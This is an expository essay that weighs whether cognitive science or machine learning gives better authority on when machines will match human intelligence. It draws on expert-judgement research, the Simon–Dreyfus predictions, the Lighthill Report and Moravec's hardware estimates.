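# Cognitive science or machine learning: who is the better authority on when machines will match human intelligence

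## The question, and what would make someone an authority on it

Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how soon machines will match human intelligence, and about which of them the public should listen to. Cognitive scientists study the mind, drawing on psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and computer modelling. Machine-learning researchers build programs that improve at tasks by fitting themselves to data or experience. A machine that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks is called human-level AI or, more commonly, artificial general intelligence (AGI), though authors define AGI in different ways.

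In 2026 Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said of the distance to AGI, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." He expected it within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form, superhuman at many tasks and clumsy at some that people find easy. The trade magazine R&D World contrasted his remark with a lecture by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and reported that Marcus thinks the whole framing is wrong. Marcus gave the lecture in October 2025, before Brockman's remark, and it went online the following March, but their positions conflict. OpenAI relies on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks. It also relies on scaling, which means improving a system by giving it more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) rather than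 new ideas. Its best-known products are large language models, deep-learning systems that learn first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and reason. Marcus considers such models flawed imitators and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now.

Each man argues from what he can see from within his discipline. Brockman said that one model gave an engineer on his team no useful help with low-level systems programming, but that its successor, given a design document, wrote the code, measured its performance and improved it. Marcus argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that the case for language models treats one of them, predicting sequences, as if it were the whole. He also listed models' blunders, such as failing to label the parts of an elephant.

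### What "how soon?" asks

Predicting when machines will match human intelligence requires answering two questions. The *target question* is which abilities make up human intelligence and which of them machines still lack. The *pace question* is how fast engineering will supply the missing abilities. Turning the answers into a date takes *forecasting skill*, the ability to turn evidence into accurate probabilities, which someone from any field can have.

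An invented example shows how much hangs on the target. Suppose that in 2026 an engineer and a psychologist agree that machines have 40 distinct human abilities and that engineers add two more each year. The engineer thinks human intelligence consists of 50 abilities. Ten are missing, so she expects human-level AI in 2031 and can truthfully say that machines are 80% of the way there. The psychologist counts 120 abilities. Eighty are missing, the wait is 40 years, and the date is 2066. If *N* is the number of abilities in the target, *m* the number machines already have and *r* the number engineers add per year, then

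wait in years = (*N* − *m*) / *r*

and the two agree about both *m* and *r*. All 35 years between them come from *N*, and no evidence about chips or investment will bring them closer. A quarrel about pace could open the same gap: if both counted 50 abilities but the psychologist expected only one new ability every four years, she would again arrive at 2066. A bare date therefore does not reveal what its author believes. Real abilities, of course, do not come in countable units of equal difficulty, and the last few may take longer than all the others together.

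Forecasting skill matters because these numbers are uncertain. If the pace could be anywhere from one to four abilities a year, the engineer's estimate of five years becomes a range of two and a half to ten. A careful forecaster would also allow some probability that the psychologist's count is right.

A percentage like Brockman's needs an *N* too. He explained that AI will manage almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, which leaves out much of what a psychologist might list. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but R&D World reports that his yardstick was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. At the other extreme is the essay *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, which dates from the time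 of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The writer had studied and used deep-learning models, and could not say whether progress since the 1950s came to 5, 0.5 or 0.05 on a scale where 100 is AGI. Models have improved enormously since then, but such a wide gap between people who know the technology suggests that they are not measuring progress towards the same thing.

### Choosing between experts from the outside

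Someone who faces rival experts can try to settle the issue personally or assess the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that philosophers have mostly preferred to assess the experts, because training gives an expert an edge that a novice cannot make up. The standard treatment, Goldman's *Experts* (2001), lists five kinds of evidence open to a novice: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

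Arguments help a novice less than one would hope, because the novice usually cannot check the premises. A novice can notice whether one side keeps rebutting the other without being rebutted in return, although a practised debater can give that impression without deserving it. In this dispute, both sides respond to objections. Brockman, for example, grants that current models fail at some very basic tasks but still thinks AGI is near.

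Counting heads is tempting, since machine-learning researchers are numerous. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when the count means anything. Let *H* be the claim that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. X's belief supports *H* to the degree that X would be likelier to hold it if it were true:

P(X believes *H* | *H*) / P(X believes *H* | not-*H*)

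Y's agreement multiplies this ratio by a further one:

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H*) / P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and not-*H*)

If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the further ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement adds support if Y was more likely to agree if X was right than if X was wrong, even if Y is not wholly independent of X. For instance, Y may have tested X's reasons and would have noticed a bad one. Machine-learning researchers read the same papers and use the same benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems), so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent opinions would. The same is true of cognitive scientists from one school. A psychologist who came to share Brockman's view from evidence about how children learn would add more support for it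 than another OpenAI engineer would.

On bias, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Brockman has a product to sell, and so a clear stake in a near date. Marcus has no such product, but he has argued in public for decades that these methods have deep limits, so he would have something to lose by changing his mind. Goldman worries more about bias shared by a whole research community, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding, because outsiders can hardly detect it.

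He thinks track records may be the best evidence. For example, only specialists can judge today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there can check on the day. People who repeatedly get such predictions right have shown that they know something. Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to test this way because their dates are far off, and people will still disagree about what should count when those dates arrive. By Huang's standard, human-level AI is already here. Narrower predictions with dates are easier to score, and Marcus has made some, as have the machine-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis.

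### When expert judgement becomes reliable

Psychologists have asked what sort of task allows anyone to build a good record. By the early 1990s, two bodies of research had reached opposite conclusions about experts' competence. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributed the conflict to the kinds of expert each had studied. Decision researchers, who found that experts performed poorly, had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers, who found that experts performed well, had looked at experts in static subjects such as physics. Shanteau listed task features that favour good judgement, and the table applies six of them to each discipline's daily work and to the forecast both make.

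| Feature that favours good judgement | Improving a learning system | Experimenting on the human mind | Forecasting human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject stays still | Partly: methods change within years | Largely | No: technology and funding both move |
| The judgement concerns things, not behaviour | Mostly things | Behaviour | Both, including the conduct of firms and governments |
| The task repeats | Yes | Yes | No: one event |
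| Feedback arrives | Within days or months | Within months or years | After years or decades |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes, through test scores | Yes, through controlled experiments | Only after agreement on the target |
| The problem splits into parts | Largely | Partly | Yes, but people dispute the parts |

Both disciplines do reasonably well in their own columns and badly in the last one.

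A better-known pair of conditions comes from two psychologists who began as opponents. Daniel Kahneman had shown how flawed human judgement is, and Gary Klein had documented the successes of experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein found that they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal" (quoted in Maital, 2009). *Expertise*, an introduction to the idea, contrasts chess and poker, where cues are reliably related to outcomes, with the stock market, where prices should already reflect public information. Practice cannot make up for an irregular environment because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate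 feedback only if the task is predictable.

By these standards, a machine-learning researcher's hunch about which training run will succeed deserves respect, but their hunch about AGI deserves much less, since nobody has experience of human-level AI arriving. Similarly, a developmental psychologist may have tested hundreds of children and know a great deal about their inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a learner prefer some generalisations over others. That does not mean she can tell which failures of a neural network will last.

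For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, collected tens of thousands of forecasts over roughly two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average they did little better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolate from the past. Specialists were no more accurate in their own subject than well-read outsiders. People who drew on many ideas did better than people who reasoned from one big theory, which is a reason to doubt the more single-minded forecasters on both sides of the AI dispute. However, forecasting technology differs from forecasting wars and elections, and AI researchers can work from measured trends that Tetlock's commentators often lacked. His later tournaments identified superforecasters, people with an unusually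 accurate record, but a good record on politics may not carry over to AI.

### Forecasting without a theory

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also forecast from theory. An astronomer can use the theory of planetary motion to calculate when the eclipse of 2130 will happen. With a comparable theory of learning, machine-learning researchers might be able to predict what a network ten times larger will be able to do.

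*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* argues that machine-learning experts lack a theory of how deep learning works. Designers mostly use rules of thumb and experiment with different architectures and settings, and mathematics explains little of what they achieve. Even basic ideas from older machine learning seem not to apply, such as overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise its examples and then fail on new ones. Deep learning has nothing like the precise equations physicists have for electrons. The paper concludes that when machine-learning experts predict AGI, they may be doing roughly what a layperson does, which is extrapolating from rapid progress.

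Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One argued that if lacking a theory counts against a forecaster, having one should count in the forecaster's favour. By that rule, the reader noted, people fifty years earlier should have trusted the builders of symbolic AI (programs that follow hand-written logical rules), who understood their systems well but forecast poorly. The same reader thought there were better reasons for distrust, such as experts changing their answers when the question is worded differently. Another reader observed that if nobody knows why deep learning works, nobody can be sure it will stop working, so the sceptic should become less sure of a late date just as the enthusiast becomes less sure of an early one.

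This second objection seems right, and it applies to Marcus as well as Brockman. Marcus says that the scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with more data and computing power, are mere observations, like the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which eventually stopped holding. Without a theory to explain a trend, we cannot tell when it will end, but the lack of a theory does not show that it has ended. The study of the mind does not supply the missing theory either. According to the essay, neuroscientists can describe how signals travel and which cells respond to which stimuli, but are still a long way from explaining abstract thought.

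### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes trespassers as experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. His cautionary example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who recommended enormous doses of vitamin C against cancer and the common cold. For Ballantyne, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Some questions are *hybridized*, meaning that a reliable answer takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The date of human-level AI is surely a hybridized question too, because *N* belongs largely to the study of minds, *r* to engineering, and *m* to both.

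An expert who knows that a question is hybridized but lacks the other field's evidence or skills has reason to be less confident. Ballantyne considers three ways to resist this conclusion, and each has a counterpart in the AI dispute.

- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* An engineer may say this of psychology, given how much neural networks have achieved with little help from it. But one has to know a field fairly well before one can reasonably dismiss it.
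- *My own field's evidence settles the matter.* A cognitive scientist may say this after showing that some human ability is beyond current models. Ballantyne asks why, in that case, the debate goes on among informed people.
- *My skills carry over.* Experiments on the transfer of learning give this only modest support. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted quickly when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper.

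Ballantyne recommends that experts either learn the other field or give confident answers only to questions within their own. He counts conditional claims as within one's own field, so a psychologist can say that if no amount of text teaches a network to reason about causes, then scaling alone will not produce human-level AI, and leave people who train networks to judge whether the condition is true. Ballantyne also suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, or judging matters outside one's field, and suggests that experts who do this work with others.

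The proposal has critics. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to decide who is a trespasser. That is hard to settle here because machine-learning researchers and psychologists both regard intelligence as their own subject. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers can defend themselves more often than philosophers have allowed, if they have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer.

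### Who claims the authority

The case for cognitive science is that nobody can estimate when machines will match human intelligence without knowing what human intelligence is. Demonstrations can mislead, because people readily credit a fluent program with abilities it lacks, and psychologists have long experience designing tests that distinguish an ability from the appearance of it. The weakness of this case is that a machine may match people at a task without having the ability people use for it, so a correct account of the human mind could be a poor guide to what engineers still have to build.

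Machine-learning researchers can reply that they know how the machines are built. They see new models before anyone else does, know what they have tried and what it cost, and have some control over what comes next. This is strong evidence about the next model or two, but it weakens with every further year, and they can't use it to decide which abilities a machine needs to match human intelligence.

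Knowledge of both fields is desirable, but people who have mastered both still disagree. In 2023, Hinton was the most cited researcher in computer science and in cognitive science, and the second most cited in psychology. Marcus has built and sold an AI company. The two expect very different things from the same technology.

Others think no field has the expertise. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2021 essay that no established discipline specialises in forecasting AI of this kind, so claims about when it will arrive neither contradict an expert consensus nor have the support of one. He still thought the subject deserved attention, and that people would have to weigh the available arguments for themselves. His point fits the last column of the table. It also means that a late date is no safer a default than an early one.

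Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, examine the dispute between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they argue that the dispute turns on beliefs about technological history more than on technical facts. Everyone involved must take a position on whether intelligence outside biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will overcome bottlenecks. Science cannot prove any of these answers, they say. They quote Hinton attributing the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

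Fisher and Severini cite the failures of people who trusted a favourite curve. Theodore Modis, a critic of the belief in endless exponential growth, argues that growth under competition follows an S-shape, rising steeply and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. He had offered the figure as notional, but the case shows that a sceptic's curve can mislead as easily as an enthusiast's. Fisher and Severini conclude that the experts should also include philosophers of history, science and technology, epistemologists and political theorists.

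The argument is strongest against forecasts that reach decades ahead. Brockman was talking about a couple of years, and over that span measured progress matters more than anyone's philosophy of history. Consulting people from more fields would not make up for the lack of feedback either, since a historian of technology has had no more practice than an engineer at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. But a historian could bring the partial independence that Goldman asks for. Someone who has studied the slow spread of electric power, for example, might catch a mistake that everyone at a machine-learning conference shares.

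## Herbert Simon and Hubert Dreyfus: predictions from psychology and philosophy, 1957–1973

In 1957 artificial intelligence had only recently been named, and cognitive science had no name yet. Herbert Simon worked on what became both, which made him as qualified as anyone in this dispute to speak for the two disciplines. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, he first studied how people make decisions with limited information and limited ability to calculate, and then wrote some of the first problem-solving programs with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. Simon also regarded a program that simulated thinking as a psychological theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him claiming that such programs deserve to be called theories as much as the differential equations of physics do.

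### Thinking as search

Newell and Simon pictured a problem as a maze. The solver starts in one state and tries to reach another using a set of permitted moves. If every state offers *n* moves and the goal is *r* moves away, the number of possible paths is *n*ʳ. With 30 moves per state and a goal ten moves away, there are about 590 trillion paths. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for ignoring most of the paths. A heuristic that kept three moves at each state would leave 59,049, though the right path might be among those it discarded.

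Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The General Problem Solver (GPS) came two years later and used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If the rules did not yet allow that move, the next goal was to reach a state where they did. This method solved puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries.

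To find out whether people think like this, Newell and Simon had people think aloud while solving logic problems. They then ran GPS on the same problem and compared its record of steps with the transcript, which they called a protocol. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined one such comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Newell and Simon had reported that the program completely explained what the person did, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". In one exception, the person realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression and went back to correct the earlier step, but GPS had nothing corresponding to this.

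If human thinking is heuristic search, and programs already search, then all that remains is to find more heuristics and build faster machines, and it is easy to go on to predict a date. In a 1958 paper that Dreyfus quotes, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to reach important theorems and worthwhile music. After the predicted dates had passed, Newell and Simon (1976) kept the idea of heuristic search and stated it as a general hypothesis about how intelligent systems solve problems.

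The protocols were limited because they came from tasks in which people can describe at least some of their steps. Nobody can describe how they recognise a friend's face or know what an ambiguous sentence means, so the method could not study those abilities. Simon had real psychological evidence, but it came from the part of the mind that most resembled his programs.

### Five predictions

Four of the predictions come from Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of Simon's address to a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. He said that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that within a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The fifth prediction comes from his 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*.

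| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | 1967 | Missed. A good candidate came in 1996, when the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
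| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed. Critics have no agreed test, but in 1997 a concert audience took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | 1967 | Missed. Computer models became influential in psychology without displacing other kinds of theory |
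| Machines will be capable of any work that a man can do | 1980 | Missed by a wide margin |

The chess prediction is the most informative, because everyone agrees on what a world champion is. Simon was right that a computer would reach that level but wrong about how soon. According to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI forecasts, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. The fifth prediction is harder to defend. "Any work" includes plumbing and nursing, so the prediction covers more than Brockman's forecast about tasks done on a computer, and puzzle-solving gave Simon almost no evidence about such work. As the Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) points out, he and Newell admitted that computers and operations research had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems.

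Someone who knew chess might have done better than someone who knew the psychology of problem-solving. In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one chess player recalls laughing at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". This recollection may be unreliable, because people tend to remember having been right and the player also puts the speech in the wrong year.

### Dreyfus's objection

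Dreyfus was a philosopher, not a psychologist or computer scientist. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led (Brey, 2001).

Dreyfus began with the record of work on chess, problem-solving and translation, and found that each had stalled after a striking early success. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In 1960 the builder of a program that proved geometry theorems expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and a leading researcher in the field called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality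 translation "grim". Dreyfus compared such progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon. In terms of the formula (*N* − *m*) / *r*, he thought some of the missing abilities had a rate of zero, so adding up the successes could not produce a date.

He then asked why progress stalled, and blamed a belief that he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he divided it into four:

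- *Biological*: the brain works with something like on-off switches, as a digital computer does.
- *Psychological*: the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, even when people are unaware of it.
- *Epistemological*: people can put all knowledge into rules, and a machine could produce intelligent behaviour by following them.
- *Ontological*: the world consists of separate facts that mean the same whatever the situation.

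The third assumption matters most for machines, because it could be true even if the first two were false. Dreyfus replied to the usual argument for it that describing a process with rules does not show that the process follows them. For example, equations can describe how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, but the solution does not work through them step by step.

Dreyfus's positive argument began with skill. In one of Simon's chess protocols, a player remarks that his opponent has left a rook undefended, and then works through possible moves. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, so he could hardly have checked every piece in turn. Dreyfus also asked why, if the player had been searching well unconsciously, he switched to slow conscious search just when he found the rook.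 He thought the player had taken in the whole board at the edge of his awareness, and that this had made one area look promising. The argument counts against treating the protocol as a full record of the player's thinking, but it does not rule out a fast unconscious process that spots features well and calculates sequences badly, which would explain the switch.

The argument from context came largely from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an expert on machine translation. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", said of a child's lost toy box. An English speaker knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. He thought giving the computer an encyclopedia would not help, because the facts people know are in a sense infinite and the machine would still have to find the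 relevant one.

Dreyfus made the same point with horse racing. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past performance, but sometimes it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish if it checked every fact that might be relevant, but if it ignores most of them, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Rules for deciding what is relevant would need further rules for deciding when to apply them. According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because they already have needs and purposes that make some things stand out.

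Dreyfus argued that those needs come from having a body. In 1965 he only mentioned this argument in a footnote, crediting the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and declined to defend it, but he did defend it in his 1972 book. Someone learning a physical skill may start with instructions, but with practice they respond to the situation without them, and Dreyfus denied that the instructions had simply become unconscious. A creature with a body also experiences things as within reach, heavy or in the way before it has formulated any facts about them. In his view, a computer has to receive all this as data, and nobody can finish writing the data down.

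Dreyfus used these arguments to classify tasks by how well programs could do them. He thought programs could handle rote association and simple formal tasks, such as draughts or elementary logic. They would make only limited progress on complex formal systems such as chess, and digital computers would make none on everyday, open-ended activity, including the translation of natural language. He recommended that people and computers work together in the meantime, with the person finding the promising area and the machine doing the calculation.

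### The chess game of 1967

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked with the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm existed because he could not imagine one. He also found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess. AI researchers gained another reply in 1967, when Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT.

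Dreyfus wrote in 1965, before Mac Hack, that no program could "play even amateur chess", so his loss to it did not show that he had misreported the facts. Simon had predicted a computer world champion by 1967, the year of the game, and a win against a philosopher fell far short of that. The game also could not show that the program chose its moves as people do.

Mac Hack's victory did count against Dreyfus's expectation of stagnation. He had seen "no reason to expect continuing progress" in AI and suspected that the limit was close, but within two years a program that used heuristics to select moves had improved enough to beat him. He was inconsistent about what machines could do at chess in principle. In one passage he called the difficulty of finite formal games "only a practical objection", because a machine could in theory calculate every line. In others he wrote that there would always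 be games that people could win and machines could not, and that a heuristic program would reach a limit in principle because it would need an ever more complicated definition of "danger". Deep Blue's victory is much better evidence against those claims than Mac Hack's, because its designers made it strong enough with enormous search and a scoring formula, without explaining how a person notices the rook.

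### Sorting the hits from the misses

Dreyfus was right about the dates, and said so two years before the deadline. He also saw how much common sense mattered when many AI researchers treated it as a detail. But he went further, arguing that machines able to handle everyday situations "could not be digital computers".

Large language models run on digital computers, and they translate well and easily tell a playpen from a writing pen. They learned to do this from enormous quantities of text, without Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia or rules for searching it. This suggests that Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules and wrong about digital machines. The models' reliance on learning does not rescue his position. He had argued that an appeal to learning could not get round the problem, since learning a language already required the human abilities in question. A defender can still say that language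 models lack something essential to human intelligence because they have no bodies or needs. That may be so, but the defender now has to identify what they lack, since translation was one of Dreyfus's own examples.

Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He did not foresee a method between simulating the brain and writing out rules. He came closer in later work with his brother, in which they contrasted Newell and Simon's school with a rival that simulated networks of neurons and took learning, rather than problem-solving, as its model of intelligence.

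In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Dreyfus's critique and four other cases, including Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that expert judgement about AI timelines is poor. Five cases chosen for their fame cannot establish how often experts are wrong, but Armstrong et al. note that the result agrees with earlier research on expertise, such as work on when experts can learn from feedback.

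*AI prediction case study 2*, the online version of the Dreyfus chapter, classes Dreyfus's method as a mixture of the outside view, non-expert judgement and philosophical argument. The *outside view* means judging a project by how similar projects have gone, without relying on the details of its plan. The difference between these methods helps to explain his mixed record. His observation that four areas of research had stalled in the same way rested on evidence that anyone could check, much of it from practitioners' own reports. But he had no comparable record to go on when he argued from the nature of human awareness to what no digital computer could do, and there he was as overconfident as the people he criticised.

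### An outsider's report for the British government

Seven years after *Alchemy*, the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked James Lighthill, an outsider to the field, to assess the state of AI. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, described him as a famous hydrodynamicist with a recent interest in biology. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

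Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading print or inferring a molecule's structure from measurements. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and mind. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and included chess programs and programs that stacked blocks on simulated tables. He found respectable if disappointing work in A and C, and very little reason to continue with B.

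His main technical argument was the *combinatorial explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities that heuristics are meant to control. He found that programs worked only when people had built a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject into them. The best chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had designed their scoring formulas. A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He also reported letters from respected scientists who thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines beyond human intelligence were possible by 2000.

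Those scientists were wrong, and Lighthill's scepticism about general systems in the twentieth century held up. His narrower judgements were less accurate. He thought the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also expected engineering and the study of the brain to separate over the next 25 years, but those networks were engineering products descended from models of neurons. Lighthill, an outsider who had spent two months on the subject, could see that the enthusiasts had missed their targets, but he had no special insight into which obstacles would last.

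The replies did not divide along disciplinary lines. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, gave AI its fullest defence. He wanted B to stand for *basic* research into the mechanisms that make intelligent behaviour possible, whether or not any animal uses them. He argued that missed forecasts were no measure of the value of what researchers had achieved, and that everyone in AI had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. Nobody could yet know whether heuristics could overcome it in large systems. He also dismissed Lighthill's suggestion that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, because a scientist's unconscious motives do not affect the merit of the work. He did confirm that Simon's fourth prediction had failed, reporting that conventional mathematicians had done much of the modelling in experimental psychology over the previous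 20 years, with mostly useless results.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, took Lighthill's side. He thought AI researchers claimed credit for programming ideas that others had found first, and that "artificial intelligence" was a harmful label for a mixed set of activities. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions. Michie saw robots as equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, so he thought calling the middle of the field "building robots" was like calling wind tunnels, rather than aerodynamics, the link between aircraft and birds.

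The report led to a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade, according to the introduction to its online edition. The assessment of someone with no stake in the field therefore had more practical effect than Simon's forecasts or Dreyfus's philosophy, although Lighthill had called it a personal view and asked that it be weighed against others.

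The remaining reply came from Christopher Longuet-Higgins of the Theoretical Psychology Unit at Edinburgh. He agreed with Lighthill that the main justification for AI was the light it could throw on human thought, but objected that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He also had some sympathy with Sutherland's defence of basic research. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) therefore slightly overstates his agreement when it places him "firmly on Lighthill's side". It also credits him with coining the term "cognitive science" in his response.

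He first wrote of the "cognitive sciences" that AI might enrich, and grouped them as mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological. He then suggested that "cognitive science in the singular" might be better, because in the end nobody could study any of these subjects in isolation. We can't tell from his text whether anyone had used the phrase before. He wanted it for a science in which researchers would write their theories of the mind as programs and find the defects by running them.

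## Whether progress must wait for an understanding of the mind: Kurzweil, Allen and Sutton

If human-level AI requires a theory of cognition, it must wait for cognitive scientists to develop one, and what they admit they don't understand is a good guide to the date. Their slow progress is irrelevant to the date if engineers can do without such a theory. Some forecasters have tried to avoid the question by predicting the hardware.

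### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. His evidence came from three decades of computer vision, which he reviewed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). A computer running at a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line, and at 100 MIPS a vehicle could follow a road. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading print relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

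To estimate how much power would match a person, Moravec needed a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) he got one from the retina, which is easy to reach and does a fairly well understood job, detecting edges and movement. He estimated that it processes ten images of a million points each second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so

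10 images × 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, in two ways. First, if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS, so this matches his estimate. Second, Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Both checks are weak because he guessed the storage per synapse and the share of Kasparov's brainpower.

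The step from the retina to the brain is even shakier. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, which the largest supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded. He also acknowledged that his total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the computing power required for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Somebody would still have to write those programs or find a way for a machine to learn them.

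Moravec did not expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer for work that a person could do, so he asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. He plotted the prices of 150 computers and arrived at the 2020s. A rough reconstruction gives 2027. If the supercomputer ran at 3 million MIPS, $1,000 bought 150 MIPS in 1998, so the price per MIPS had to fall by a factor of about 670,000, or a little over 19 halvings. At 18 months each, they take 29 years.

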